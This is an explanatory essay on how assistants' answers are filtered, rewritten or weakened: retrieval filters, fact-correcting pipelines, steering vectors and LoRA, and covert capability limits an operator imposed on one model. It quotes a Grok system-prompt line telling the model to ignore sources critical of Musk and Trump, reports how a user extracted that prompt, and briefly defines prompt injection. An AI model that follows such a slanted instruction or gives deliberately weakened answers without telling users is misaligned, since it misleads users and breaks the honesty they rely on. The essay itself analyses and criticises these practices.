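Companies often set permissions too loosely. A salary spreadsheet that someone shared with the whole company by mistake may go unnoticed for years, until an assistant finds it in seconds. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* describes a setting for this problem called Restricted Content Discovery. Administrators apply it to individual sites in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files. The setting keeps a site's files out of Copilot and organisation-wide search but doesn't change who can open them.

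Office 365 for IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) explains that when Copilot queries Microsoft's search service for relevant files, the service leaves out the protected sites, so Copilot can't use their files. The 2025 version of Microsoft's documentation lists an exception for files that a user owns or has recently worked with. In July 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced changes to give organisations stronger control over what appears in Copilot, and by early August it was deploying them.

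An older Microsoft feature, Restricted SharePoint Search, uses an allow-list. Administrators switch off organisation-wide search and choose up to 100 sites that Copilot may still search, although users still get results from their own files. According to Microsoft's announcement of the feature (2024), Copilot displays a notice that an administrator has restricted its access to certain sites. Users can tell from the notice that a filter exists, but not whether it affected a particular answer. Microsoft will retire the feature by January 31, 2027, according to Directions on Microsoft (2024).

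### Ranking, cuts and screening

Search engines rank their results, and AI systems take the highest-ranked ones. If a system passes on ten results, a page ranked fortieth is left out of the context, just as a page on a blocked site would be. The search provider controls the ranking, which can also depend on the user's location. The developer has some control over how much search material reaches the model. OpenAI offers three settings for this, but none guarantees a particular number of sources. A separate limit applies to how much text a long series of searches can return.

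Newer versions of Anthropic's tool add a step called *dynamic filtering*, in which Claude writes and runs a short program that selects which parts of the search results enter the context. This is meant to save tokens, since much of what a search returns is irrelevant to the question. In the formula from the first section, R(M_θ(q, F(S(q)))), the filter F was separate from the model M_θ, but with dynamic filtering the model writes part of F for each request. A program that keeps only passages containing the word "recall", for example, could drop a notice headed "Important safety information". Because the model writes the program, a new model could filter differently even if no operator had changed a rule. Developers who want to avoid this can have Claude call the search directly.

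By default, the reply the developer receives includes both the search results and the output of the filtering program, so an auditor can compare the two. However, the auditor can read only the address, title and date of each result, because Anthropic encrypts the text. Developers can also choose to drop the result blocks from the reply, which makes the comparison impossible. Anthropic's *Web tools* describes a different log, for organisations that use Claude's desktop app. One of its entries records the number of results, the length of the query and whether the search succeeded, but not the query itself.

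Some systems then screen the retrieved passages for safety, as NVIDIA's toolkit allows. The operator sets the screening policy. A rejected passage leaves no trace in the context, so only the operator's logs would show that it was retrieved.

### Telling the model to ignore a source

An operator can also let a document through the filter and instruct the model to ignore it. The document is then still part of F(S(q)), and only the system prompt keeps its contents out of the answer. The filter and the model's weights are unchanged.

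xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this for a short time in February 2025. It had just released Grok 3, a chatbot that Musk promoted as "maximally truth-seeking". A user asked Grok who spread the most disinformation on X, Musk's social network, and demanded to see its instructions, as Al-Sibai reported in *Get Grokked*. The instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat's *xAI’s new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* traces the screenshots to a user who posts on X as Wyatt Walls.

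Screenshots like these would be weak evidence by themselves, because a language model can invent instructions it never received, but xAI confirmed that these instructions were real. Nolan's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He also said that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) dates both the first reports and the confirmation to February 23.

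When Fortune then asked the same questions, Grok answered that Musk "amplifies disinformation". One would expect this if the limit had been in the instructions, since removing a line of text restored the answer without retraining. But this is only one reply, and Grok's answers varied. The Decoder had found examples of Grok defending Musk and Trump even before the instruction came to light. The reports don't compare answers with and without the line under controlled conditions, so they show that the instruction existed but not how much it affected Grok's answers.

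Babuschkin also argued that the episode showed the value of letting users see the prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the same prompt barred Grok from displaying it. Babuschkin said this was only to stop the text from appearing in answers by accident. The instruction came to light because a user happened to ask.

In April 2025 The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk or Trump as the biggest spreader of misinformation, even when The Decoder rephrased the question. It inferred that xAI had changed the behaviour on purpose. That may be right, but the article identifies no new instruction, and different search results or further training could have had the same effect. Since both models gave the same new answer, the cause may have been something they shared, such as a prompt, but this is a guess. In July 2025 xAI did change the prompt, telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints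 are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, 2025). That instruction is milder, because a model can discount a source and still report what it contains.

### What the model can still do

A retrieval filter changes F but not θ. The model can still read and summarise documents, and it still has whatever it learned in training. With Microsoft's setting on, Copilot will not retrieve a file from a restricted site when an employee asks a general question. But Microsoft says the setting covers only discovery and does not apply when Copilot works with material that is already in use. An employee who has the file open can therefore ask for a summary of it. The file and the employee's permissions are the same in both cases, and no one has to retrain the model.

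A system may be unable to answer a question once a filter removes the sources, even if the answer is in the model's weights. Suppose someone tests a system on 100 questions, 50 about events before the model's knowledge cutoff and 50 about events after it. With sources, the system answers 90 correctly. A filter then removes every source that contains an answer. If the system lets the model answer from memory, it answers 40 of the older questions correctly and none of the newer ones, so the score falls from 90 to 40. If the system prompt restricts the model to the supplied sources, the score falls to 0, although the answers to 40 of the questions are still in the weights.

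The model knew the answers to 40 of the questions, but a tester who saw only the zero would probably conclude that it knew nothing about the subject. The filter removed the documents, and the sources-only rule stopped the model from answering from memory. Lifting the rule would bring back 40 correct answers, while lifting the filter would bring back all 90.

For the 50 newer questions, the model doesn't know the answer and the filter also hid it. The filtered source may have been the system's only way to get the fact. The model would have understood the dehumidifier recall notice, but with the notice filtered out, the system may not be able to tell the owner about the recall.

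The sources-only rule can also prevent wrong answers. If the model answered all 100 questions from memory, it would get 40 right and 60 wrong. With the rule, it gives no right answers but no wrong ones either, which a hospital might well prefer. A model that answered the older questions from memory and admitted that it didn't know the newer ones would do better still, with 40 right and at most 10 wrong, but it would have to be able to tell the older questions from the newer ones.

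Real cutoffs are less sharp than the one in this example. Walters and colleagues turned off search for GPT-5.6 Luna and asked it 103 questions about facts that had changed after its training. It answered 24 correctly. They treat this score as a measure of how much a model can infer without looking anything up.

### From "nothing found" to "nothing there"

When a filter removes a relevant source, the model may give an unsupported answer instead of saying it doesn't know. In the dehumidifier example, the filter drops the maker's recall notice. The model could accurately write "I found no recall notice in these sources". But because the user asked a yes-or-no question, it answers "No, this model has not been recalled", although nothing in its context supports that.

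How much a failed search shows depends on whether the search could have succeeded. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that a recall exists, and let r be the chance that the system would retrieve the notice if there were one. Assuming the system never retrieves a notice that doesn't exist, then after a search that finds nothing,

P(recall | nothing found) = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p)

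Suppose the probability of a recall, p, is 10%. If the system would find a real notice 90% of the time (r = 0.9), a search that finds no notice lowers the probability to about 1%, and "probably not" is a fair answer. If the filter excludes the only site that carries the notice, r is 0 and the probability stays at 10%, however many pages the search returns.

The model has no good way to estimate r because it has no access to what the filter removed. The operator can estimate it better because it knows which sites are on the list. The system could add a line to the context with the number of results it removed or the names of the sites it searched. This would give the model some basis for choosing between "no" and "I couldn't check the manufacturer's site".

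### Can an outsider detect a filter?

Most people who study deployed assistants can see only the answers and the sources listed with them, not the search results. In *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 160,860 citations from four Chinese assistants: Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. In June and July 2026 they asked 614 questions three times on each assistant's website and app. The questions came from consumer and professional fields such as food, home appliances, health and law, so the study does not test political censorship.

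News sites received 28.8% of the citations that the researchers could classify, companies' own sites 12.9% and government sites 4.5%. In Doubao's app, a single domain received 28.6% of all citations. The researchers connect this to the ecosystem around Douyin, which ByteDance owns along with Doubao. The same assistant often cited different pages in its app and on its website. For 64.2% of the questions put to Qwen, the app and website had no cited pages in common.

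Filters may have affected these numbers, but this can't be confirmed from the data. Zhen and colleagues acknowledge that they collected only pages that had already reached the citation list, so they had neither the full set of candidates nor the rejected pages. If government pages were also 4.5% of the candidates, the assistants cited them at the same rate as other pages. If they were 9% of the candidates, they were about half as likely to be cited as other pages. Even if the share of candidates were known, a low citation rate might come from a written rule, from the ranking, or from government pages that answered the questions badly.

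The difference between the app and the website is stronger evidence. The questions and the company are the same, so something about the two systems must differ. They might use different search engines, different settings or different models, and only some of these would count as a filter. (The researchers' institute also shares its name with Aidso, the monitoring tool that collected the data.)

Citation lists are also an imperfect record of what the model used. DeepSeek and Yuanbao mark where a source supports the answer, but 39.3% of the sources they listed had no such mark. About 13% of the brands the four assistants mentioned did not appear in any of the sources cited at the time. Those brands may have come from the model's training or from pages it read but did not list.

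Seo and colleagues ran a similar study of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, using 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Differences between providers accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. The researchers take this as a sign that the search infrastructure matters more than the model's ability. That is plausible, but each provider also trains its own models, often in similar ways, so the differences could come from the weights as well as the search.

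A model can also fail to use a source that no filter removed. Walters and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. They collected 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, such as footballers' clubs, drug labels and company finances. For almost all of these facts, they gave GPT-5.6 Luna and six setups of openly published models the same ten search results, which always included the page with the current answer. Any errors therefore arose after retrieval.

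Depending on the model, in between 2.6% and 76.0% of searches the model opened no pages and relied on the snippets, the short extracts in the list of results. Luna did this in 53.6% of cases when it used its own web search. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Still, on plain questions with search, the seven setups were correct in 85.8% to 95.4% of the cases where they gave an answer.

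The models themselves chose when to open a page, so those two rates alone don't show that reading helped. A further test is more convincing. The researchers took about 50 outdated claims about sports and compared what happened when a model had to find the right page in the results with what happened when they put that page directly into the prompt:

| Model | Accepted the outdated claim when it had to find the page | Accepted it when the page was in the prompt |
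|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

Once the page was in the context, nearly all the failures disappeared for gemma-4-31b and gpt-oss-20b, but half remained for qwen3-8b, so having the evidence was not enough for that model.

To see why, Walters and colleagues measured which answer the network favoured at each layer. They used prompts that contained both an outdated claim about a footballer's club and his current Wikipedia page. When qwen3-8b failed, the new club was ahead early in the upper layers, but the old one overtook it in the last few. The page had affected the calculation, but not enough to change the answer. The researchers observed these layers without intervening in them, so they did not establish what caused the failure. They also tested only one proprietary model, and sports questions produced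 most of the severe failures.

To a user, all this looks just like filtering, because the current page is on the web and the assistant has searched, yet the answer is out of date. An auditor with the logs can check whether the page was among the results, whether the model opened it, and whether its text reached the context. Without the logs, an auditor can't rule out a filter but has no good grounds for alleging one.

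### Why operators filter

Permission filters are the easiest kind to defend, because they are meant to keep information such as a colleague's medical records out of an answer. Directions on Microsoft reports that some organisations found Copilot returning sensitive information because nobody had properly limited who could see it. The files were already exposed, but this began to matter only when a good search tool made them easy to find.

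Filters also have a lot of poor material to keep out. Seo and colleagues judged that 27.1% of the citations they could check came from a type of source unsuited to the question, such as a personal blog cited on a medical matter. For most models, the rate in fields such as health and finance was nearly double the rate in other fields. A language model classified the sources by type, so it would probably have counted a careful blog post by a doctor as unsuitable, which is the same kind of mistake a domain filter makes.

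A system that cites suitable sources can still misrepresent them. GPT-5 drew only 8.0% of its citations from unsuitable sources but misrepresented the source in 42.3% of its citations. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Filtering sources could reduce Haiku's use of unsuitable ones, which was its main problem, but would do little about GPT-5's misrepresentations.

Someone may also write a page to spread a falsehood, or hide instructions for the model in it, an attack called *prompt injection*. Screening can remove such a page before the model reads it, but it has to cover snippets as well as full pages. Walters and colleagues warn that a model may repeat misleading text from a snippet without opening the page.

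These filters select pages by who may read them, where they come from, or whether they contain an attack on the system, whereas Grok's instruction selected them by their conclusions. An auditor can check whether a rule does this by asking if it would still have removed a page that reached the opposite conclusion. A permission filter or a ban on anonymous blogs would have, but Grok's instruction would have let the page through. A rule can pass this test and still be slanted, because an operator could get much the same result with a list of blocked domains that included every newspaper critical of the operator's owner. To catch that, the auditor would need to see the list and compare it with the sites left off it.

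## Rewriting an answer, and weakening it without notice

Unlike a retrieval filter, which changes the material the model works from, a rewriter edits what the model has already written. The user sees a single reply with no sign of the edits. Operators can also weaken an answer while the model is producing it, so no better draft ever exists. Anthropic announced limits of this kind for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and withdrew them within days.

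### What a rewriter does to a draft

Suppose the assistant has read the dehumidifier recall notice and drafted a good answer. The software might then mask personal data by replacing it with a label such as "phone number removed". Fixed patterns find data with a regular shape, like card numbers, and trained detectors find names and addresses. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, a set of checks for developers, lets them choose between masking such data and blocking the whole reply. Because a pattern matches the form of a text and not its purpose, a rule that masks every phone number would also remove the maker's recall hotline, which is the information the owner most needs.

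Other rewriters compare the draft with sources and correct whatever doesn't match. Microsoft added such a feature to its Azure AI Content Safety service in 2024, for products that answer from a set of documents. A rewriter may also soften a sentence. "Unplug the machine now" could become "You may wish to contact the manufacturer", which is true but much less useful.

The system may instead remove the sentence. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on reducing false statements without retraining the model. One method it covers, *conformal factuality*, works only by removing claims. It splits a draft into small claims, scores how uncertain each one is and drops the least reliable. Developers set the cut-off on a sample of test questions so that errors stay below a chosen rate. This guarantee holds on average for questions that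 resemble the sample, so any single answer can still contain an error.

Finally, the system can discard the draft and show a canned refusal or a new reply from a second model. Aligner, which Ji and colleagues built in 2024, is a well-known system of the second kind. They trained a small model on questions, each paired with an answer and a better version of that answer. They also included answers that needed no change, so that it would learn to leave good ones alone. Aligner needs only the question and the draft, so an operator can put it behind any model, including one whose weights only the developer can access. The researchers reported average gains of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness across 11 models. Scores like these rate each new reply as a whole, so they don't show which facts it dropped.

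### Correcting a draft claim by claim

RARR, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes smaller changes. It looks for evidence on the claims in a draft, checks whether the draft agrees with that evidence, and edits the unsupported parts while trying to keep the author's meaning. The researchers compared it with EFEC, an editor trained for the purpose, on the same drafts and evidence. Huang reports that on answers to Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, EFEC raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points and RARR raised it by 8.0. A developer who looked only at support would have chosen EFEC, even though it preserved the original intent in only 16.0% of cases, compared with 90.0% for RARR.

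A newer pipeline from IBM, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FactCorrector*, describe, follows the same plan with more elaborate checking. Suppose the assistant's draft makes five claims about the recall:

1. The maker has recalled this machine.
2. A part in it can overheat and cause a fire.
3. It affects serial numbers that begin with 24.
4. Owners can get a refund.
5. The recall covers 40,000 machines.

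The maker's notice supports the first three, and another page on its site supports the refund. Nothing supports the figure of 40,000.

The pipeline first splits the draft into these claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. For example, "It affects serial numbers" becomes "The recall affects serial numbers". To find evidence, a language model then writes a search query for each claim, and the pipeline collects the top results, with up to 4,000 characters of text from each linked page.

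Next, a model estimates whether each passage supports each claim, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The pipeline combines these estimates with a starting probability for each passage, such as 0.99 for one from a reliable source, to calculate how likely each claim is to be true. Every claim starts at 0.5 and counts as true if it ends higher, false if it ends lower, and unverified if it stays at exactly 0.5, for instance because no passage bears on it.

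A language model then edits the draft. It receives the false claims with the evidence about them, and the unverified claims, which it should leave out. The pipeline scores the new version the same way as the old one and keeps it only if a larger share of its claims has support. The pipeline repeats this cycle until the share reaches a target or stops rising.

Now suppose the search finds the recall notice but misses the refund page. Claims 4 and 5 both stay at 0.5, so the pipeline can't distinguish the real refund from the invented 40,000, and the editor removes both.

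Designers disagree about what to do with a claim that has no evidence either way. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (2025) describes a pipeline that retrieves five web pages for each claim, keeps the best four-sentence passage and edits the draft only if the passage conflicts with it. This pipeline would have kept the refund claim, but also the 40,000 figure. Neither policy is right for every product. A medical service might rather lose a true sentence than keep a false one, while someone asking about a refund would probably rather see the claim with a warning that the system couldn't confirm it.

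The filters described in the previous section can also limit the checker's search. If the list of approved sites omits the maker's site, the pipeline may delete a correct sentence that the model took from its weights or from a page the user supplied. An operator who sees the deletion in the logs might conclude that the model made the claim up.

Some correctors work without a search. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about its own draft, answers them separately and revises the draft. This can catch mistakes, but the answers come from the same weights that produced them. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) makes this objection to self-correction and adds that correctors with a search often depend on a single search channel. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which another attempt without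 outside feedback left errors in place or introduced new ones. Huang thinks the value of a second pass depends on whether it has information that the first one lacked.

### More support, less content

The five-claim example needs two measurements. *Precision* is the share of claims in a text that have support:

precision = supported claims in the text / all claims in the text

Before the rewrite it is 4/5, or 80%. Afterwards three claims remain, all with support, so it is 3/3, or 100%. The second measurement is how much of the draft's good content survived:

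share kept = supported claims that survive / supported claims in the draft

The rewrite removed the only false claim and kept 3/4, or 75%, of the true ones. A rewriter that deleted everything except the first sentence would also score 100% on precision, but it would keep 25% of the true claims.

Researchers know about this problem, and many report a combined score. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use one that rewards a text for reaching K supported claims, where K is the median number of claims per answer. If S is the number of supported claims,

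recall = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

combined score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The scores depend on K, the number of claims the evaluator expects an answer to contain. When K is 4, the draft scores 0.89 and the rewrite 0.86, so the edit looks slightly harmful. When K is 3, the draft still scores 0.89 but the rewrite scores a perfect 1, so the same edit looks like an improvement. Reporting precision separately from the share of claims kept avoids this problem.

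On VELI5, a collection of everyday questions with human and deliberately faulty answers, FactCorrector raised average precision by 0.21. With Meta's Llama 3.3, for example, precision rose from 0.78 to 0.97. But the pipeline's own fact-checker produced these scores, and it ran on the same language model that had guided the corrections, so the scores partly measure how well the corrected answers matched that model's judgments.

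A small human evaluation is more informative. Reviewers looked at 30 corrected answers, which had originally contained an average of 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones. The pipeline corrected 67.4% of the wrong claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. On average, it fixed about one and a half wrong claims per answer and lost just over one correct claim. Thirty answers are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but the loss of correct claims was substantial.

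The researchers also tested the correctors on 100 claims that they took to be true, providing both supporting and conflicting evidence. The correctors should have changed nothing. Another model judged that FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87 claims when it used Mixtral, but only 60 when it used Llama. Llama preserved the meaning of 17 when it was simply asked to correct the claims from memory.

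Correction therefore helps most when the draft is bad. On a set of history questions where the original answers were already about 90% accurate, FactCorrector barely improved accuracy. The researchers tried four other methods with four models each, and in 12 of the 16 combinations the corrected answers were less accurate than the originals. An operator who runs a corrector on every reply may well make the good ones less accurate.

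### What checking adds to the wait

A model that writes 60 tokens a second takes 10 seconds to write a 600-token answer. If the system checks the whole draft before showing any of it, and checking and editing take another three seconds, the user waits 13 seconds to see the first word.

Checking can be slow because the number of model calls FactCorrector needs grows with the number of claims times the number of passages. Five claims and eight passages make 40 pairings, and a second round of checking requires judging claims again. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also trained a small add-on that lets a language model make corrections in a single call. It improved precision less than the full pipeline did, with each of the four models used to score the results.

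Alternatively, the system can release the answer in pieces. A 60-token piece takes one second to write. If checking it takes 0.3 seconds and runs while the model writes the next piece, the user sees the first words after 1.3 seconds and the last after 10.3. The total time hardly changes, but the user can start reading much sooner.

However, the checker then has to assess each piece without the rest of the answer. A piece might end with "This fault can cause a fire", while the next begins "but only in machines made before March". Without the second half, the checker may remove the claim as too broad. A phone number split between two pieces may match no pattern in either. The system can hold back one extra piece to give the checker more context, which raises the delay to about two seconds, but an important qualification may come 300 tokens later. By then the user has read the earlier text,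 so the system has to either leave the mistake or visibly retract text.

### Changing an answer as the model writes it

Some methods avoid the wait by intervening in each choice of token. In *context-aware decoding*, the system runs the model twice at each step, once with the retrieved document and once without, and favours tokens that the document made more likely. Write p₊ for a token's probability with the document and p₋ for its probability without it. One version of the score is

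score = 2 log p₊ − log p₋

Suppose the next word could be "recalled" or "safe". With the notice in the context, the model gives "recalled" a probability of 0.3 and "safe" 0.4, so ordinary generation is more likely to produce "safe". Without the notice, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4. The formula gives "recalled" the higher score, log 0.9 against log 0.4, because the notice tripled the probability of "recalled" and left that of "safe" unchanged.

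The user sees text immediately, although the second run roughly doubles the computation for each token. The method relies on the document being correct, so if the notice contains a wrong date, the system may push the model towards that date. It also can't easily undo an earlier choice. Huang points out that once the model has named the wrong person, adjusting the next words may just produce a fluent sentence about that person.

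For an auditor, the main difference is whether an unaltered draft exists. After a post-generation rewrite, the operator can have both the draft and the displayed answer, and comparing them shows every change. When the system alters the answer during generation, the operator has to rerun the request with the intervention off to learn what the model would otherwise have written. A single rerun isn't enough, because the software picks tokens partly at random.

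### Claude Fable 5's hidden limits

Fable 5 came with a *system card*, a long document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card disclosed limits on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the software that prepares and runs the training of large models, or designing specialised chips. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quoted it at length the day after the launch in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. According to the original passage, these limits, unlike the safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, would "not be visible to the user". Fable would answer the request itself instead of handing it to another model, but the answer would be worse.

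The simplest of the passage's three example methods is *prompt modification*, in which software changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. The user never sees the added line.

A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that the system adds to the model's activations, the intermediate results of its calculation:

a′ = a + αv

Here a is the list of activations at some layer, v is the vector added to them, and α (alpha) sets how strongly v is applied. To find v, researchers can run the model on two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as true and false statements, and subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. Adding v then tends to make the output more like the first set.

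Steering can also improve answers. In one experiment that Huang describes, researchers steered a small Llama model towards truthfulness, and the share of its answers that were both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. The model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, so the steering affected more than truthfulness. To weaken answers, an operator would steer the model in a direction that makes them worse.

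The third method, *parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones alone. In a common version, LoRA, the system adds the product of two thin tables of numbers to a large table W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two contain about 65,500 together, or 0.4% as many. Because the addition is so small, a server can attach it for one request and leave it off for the next. (The single-call corrector that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained is a LoRA add-on too.)

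Anthropic hasn't published which of these methods it used at launch or how it set them up. Its revised *System Card* (2026) describes the original safeguards only as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". It also reports that early prototypes of the safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic calls apparent distress in the model. According to Anthropic, the model showed no more of this distress with the launched version than without the safeguards. The reasoning failures suggest that it is hard to weaken an answer in one subject without breaking the reasoning behind it.

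Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The rate for those organisations could be much higher than the average. If they sent only 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would affect around 30% of their requests. They probably sent a much larger share, so the true rate would be lower, but Anthropic didn't publish it.

### The objections

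Researchers objected within hours. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a user could ask Fable for help and receive a deliberately weakened answer with no way to know. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without its user's knowledge is itself misaligned. He could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He accepted Anthropic's right to use the visible safeguards, though he found them oversensitive, and asked why it hadn't simply used a classifier for AI research as well.

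Hidden limits make it harder to trust answers even to requests they don't target. An engineer who gets a disappointing answer about training a model can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or its answer was deliberately weakened, even if Anthropic was right that the limits would affect very few requests. If the system visibly blocked those requests instead, the engineer would know that any answer that came through was the model's best attempt.

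Others objected to the restriction itself. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that safety is a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would go on using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He proposed instead that the leading laboratory agree not to use its top model on frontier AI, and that everyone else have access to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Behnam Neyshabur, a former co-lead of Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease involves building AI.

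Anthropic had given its reasons for the limits in the card. It feared that Fable would help other developers build equally dangerous systems, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors, even for commercial reasons, and treats the secrecy as the serious mistake. Making the limits visible answers the objection to secrecy, but doesn't settle whether Anthropic should refuse that help.

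### The case for hiding a safeguard, and the reversal

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguards visible that week. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as those about cybersecurity and biology already did. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement from Anthropic's developer account on why it had hidden them. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship quickly with few false positives.

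This argument has some merit. If the system shows a notice whenever it intervenes, an attacker can see whether a change of wording worked, so the designer needs a wide safety margin. Without the notice, an attacker learns less and the margin can be thinner. Anthropic warned of more false positives after the change, which fits this argument, but it has published no false-positive rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much narrower the hidden limits were.

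Comparing safeguards by their number of false positives also leaves out how much harm each one does. When a visible safeguard flags someone by mistake, they know they are getting an answer from a weaker model, whereas a hidden one gives them bad advice that looks good, and they may spend days using it to train a model. Suppose the visible version makes 50 mistakes that waste 10 minutes each, and the hidden one makes 10 that waste eight hours each. The visible version then wastes about 8 hours and the hidden one 80. These figures are invented, but the hidden version would have to make far fewer mistakes to make up for a difference like that.

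The secrecy was also incomplete, because Anthropic disclosed in a 319-page document that the limits existed. The most determined developers could therefore be on their guard, while customers who hadn't read the document had no warning.

Anthropic kept the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company now also cited national security, saying it didn't want Claude to help adversaries optimise their chips. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. Lambert gave Anthropic credit for changing quickly but said the change did not fully repair the broken trust.

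### Between the system and the model

According to the original card, Fable 5 itself still answered when the original limits applied, although some reports of the episode describe a silent switch to a weaker model. An auditor could detect a switch from a record of which model answered, but that record would not have revealed the original limits, because it would have correctly listed Fable 5.

In the formula R(M_θ(q, F(S(q)))), an ordinary rewriter is R. The three methods on the card act earlier:

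| Method | What the operator changes | The trained weights θ | Unweakened draft to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-generation rewriting | The finished text | Unchanged | Yes, if the operator keeps it |
| Prompt modification | The text the model receives | Unchanged | None |
| Steering vector | The activations during the calculation | Unchanged | None |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of weights added to θ | Original numbers kept, new ones added | None |

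Prompt modification is clearly part of the system rather than the model, since an operator who logs the full context can find the added line. A steering vector is harder to classify. It leaves the stored weights unchanged, but the model no longer performs the calculation they define. Adding the same vector to a layer's output for every token is mathematically equivalent to changing a constant in that layer, and such constants are weights. With LoRA, the added numbers come from training, like the rest of the weights, and the model runs on the original weights θ plus those numbers.

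In practice, a limit can be treated as separate from the model itself if the operator can remove it for the next request without retraining anything. By that test, all three methods are inference-time mediation, like the probes that read a model's activations. The same stored weights could answer a question about gardening with their full capability a moment later.

The distinction also affects how long a limit lasts. Ansari notes that further training can remove controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. A steering vector acts inside the model, but the operator's server applies it, so it would remain in place after a customer retrained the weights on that server. It might no longer work as the operator intended, though, because retraining changes the activations.

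An engineer who asked Fable 5 about training pipelines on its first day and got a vague answer would have seen no refusal, no notice and no change of model. The engineer would naturally have concluded that Fable hadn't learned much about the subject.

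## Limits inside the model: missing knowledge and trained refusal

Sometimes a model's weights are the cause of a vague answer, although an engineer who blamed Fable 5's training for one could have been wrong. Limits in the weights can arise in four ways. The model may never have learned the facts. Its developer may have confined them to one group of weights during training and then deleted that group. The developer may have used *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a finished model stop showing certain knowledge. Or the model may still have the facts, but training has made it tend to refuse or say something false.

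A user can get the same unhelpful reply in all of these cases. They differ in what it takes to get the answer back:

| Case | What happens to the weights | Effect of later training | Effect of a supplied document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Training never adjusts them towards the facts | Has to teach the facts more or less from scratch | Usually enough for an answer |
| Localised, then removed | The developer sets one group of weights to zero | About as slow as teaching a model that never learned them | Probably enough, though untested |
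| Unlearned | Further training disrupts the knowledge but may not erase it | Often brings it back quickly | Depends on the method |
| Refused or misstated | Training changes what the model tends to say | Can bring the facts out even if the new training text doesn't contain them | The model may still refuse |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has no training data on any subject. A model can also lack knowledge of one particular subject, regardless of date, because the developer removed text about it before training, which is called *training-data filtering*. In both cases, the model never trained on text containing the missing facts, so rewording the question won't draw them out.

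### Training a model without one subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose safeguards have to be in the weights because the download doesn't include the developer's classifiers.

The researchers built a two-stage filter to remove documents about biology related to bioweapons from the training data. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 500 billion from English web pages and then 50 billion in a final stage that had more science and more exam-style questions.

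The first stage checks each document against a word list. To build the list, the researchers used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the target subject, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The list includes "filoviruses" but also "bioinformatics" and "vertebrate cells", so a single match is weak evidence that a document is about the target subject. Only documents with at least two listed terms go on to the second stage. The other 91.6% go straight into the training data.

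A classifier then scores the flagged documents and keeps those below a threshold. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but the same facts can appear on the web in many forms, so the researchers had a language model rewrite some examples as lectures, articles and exams.

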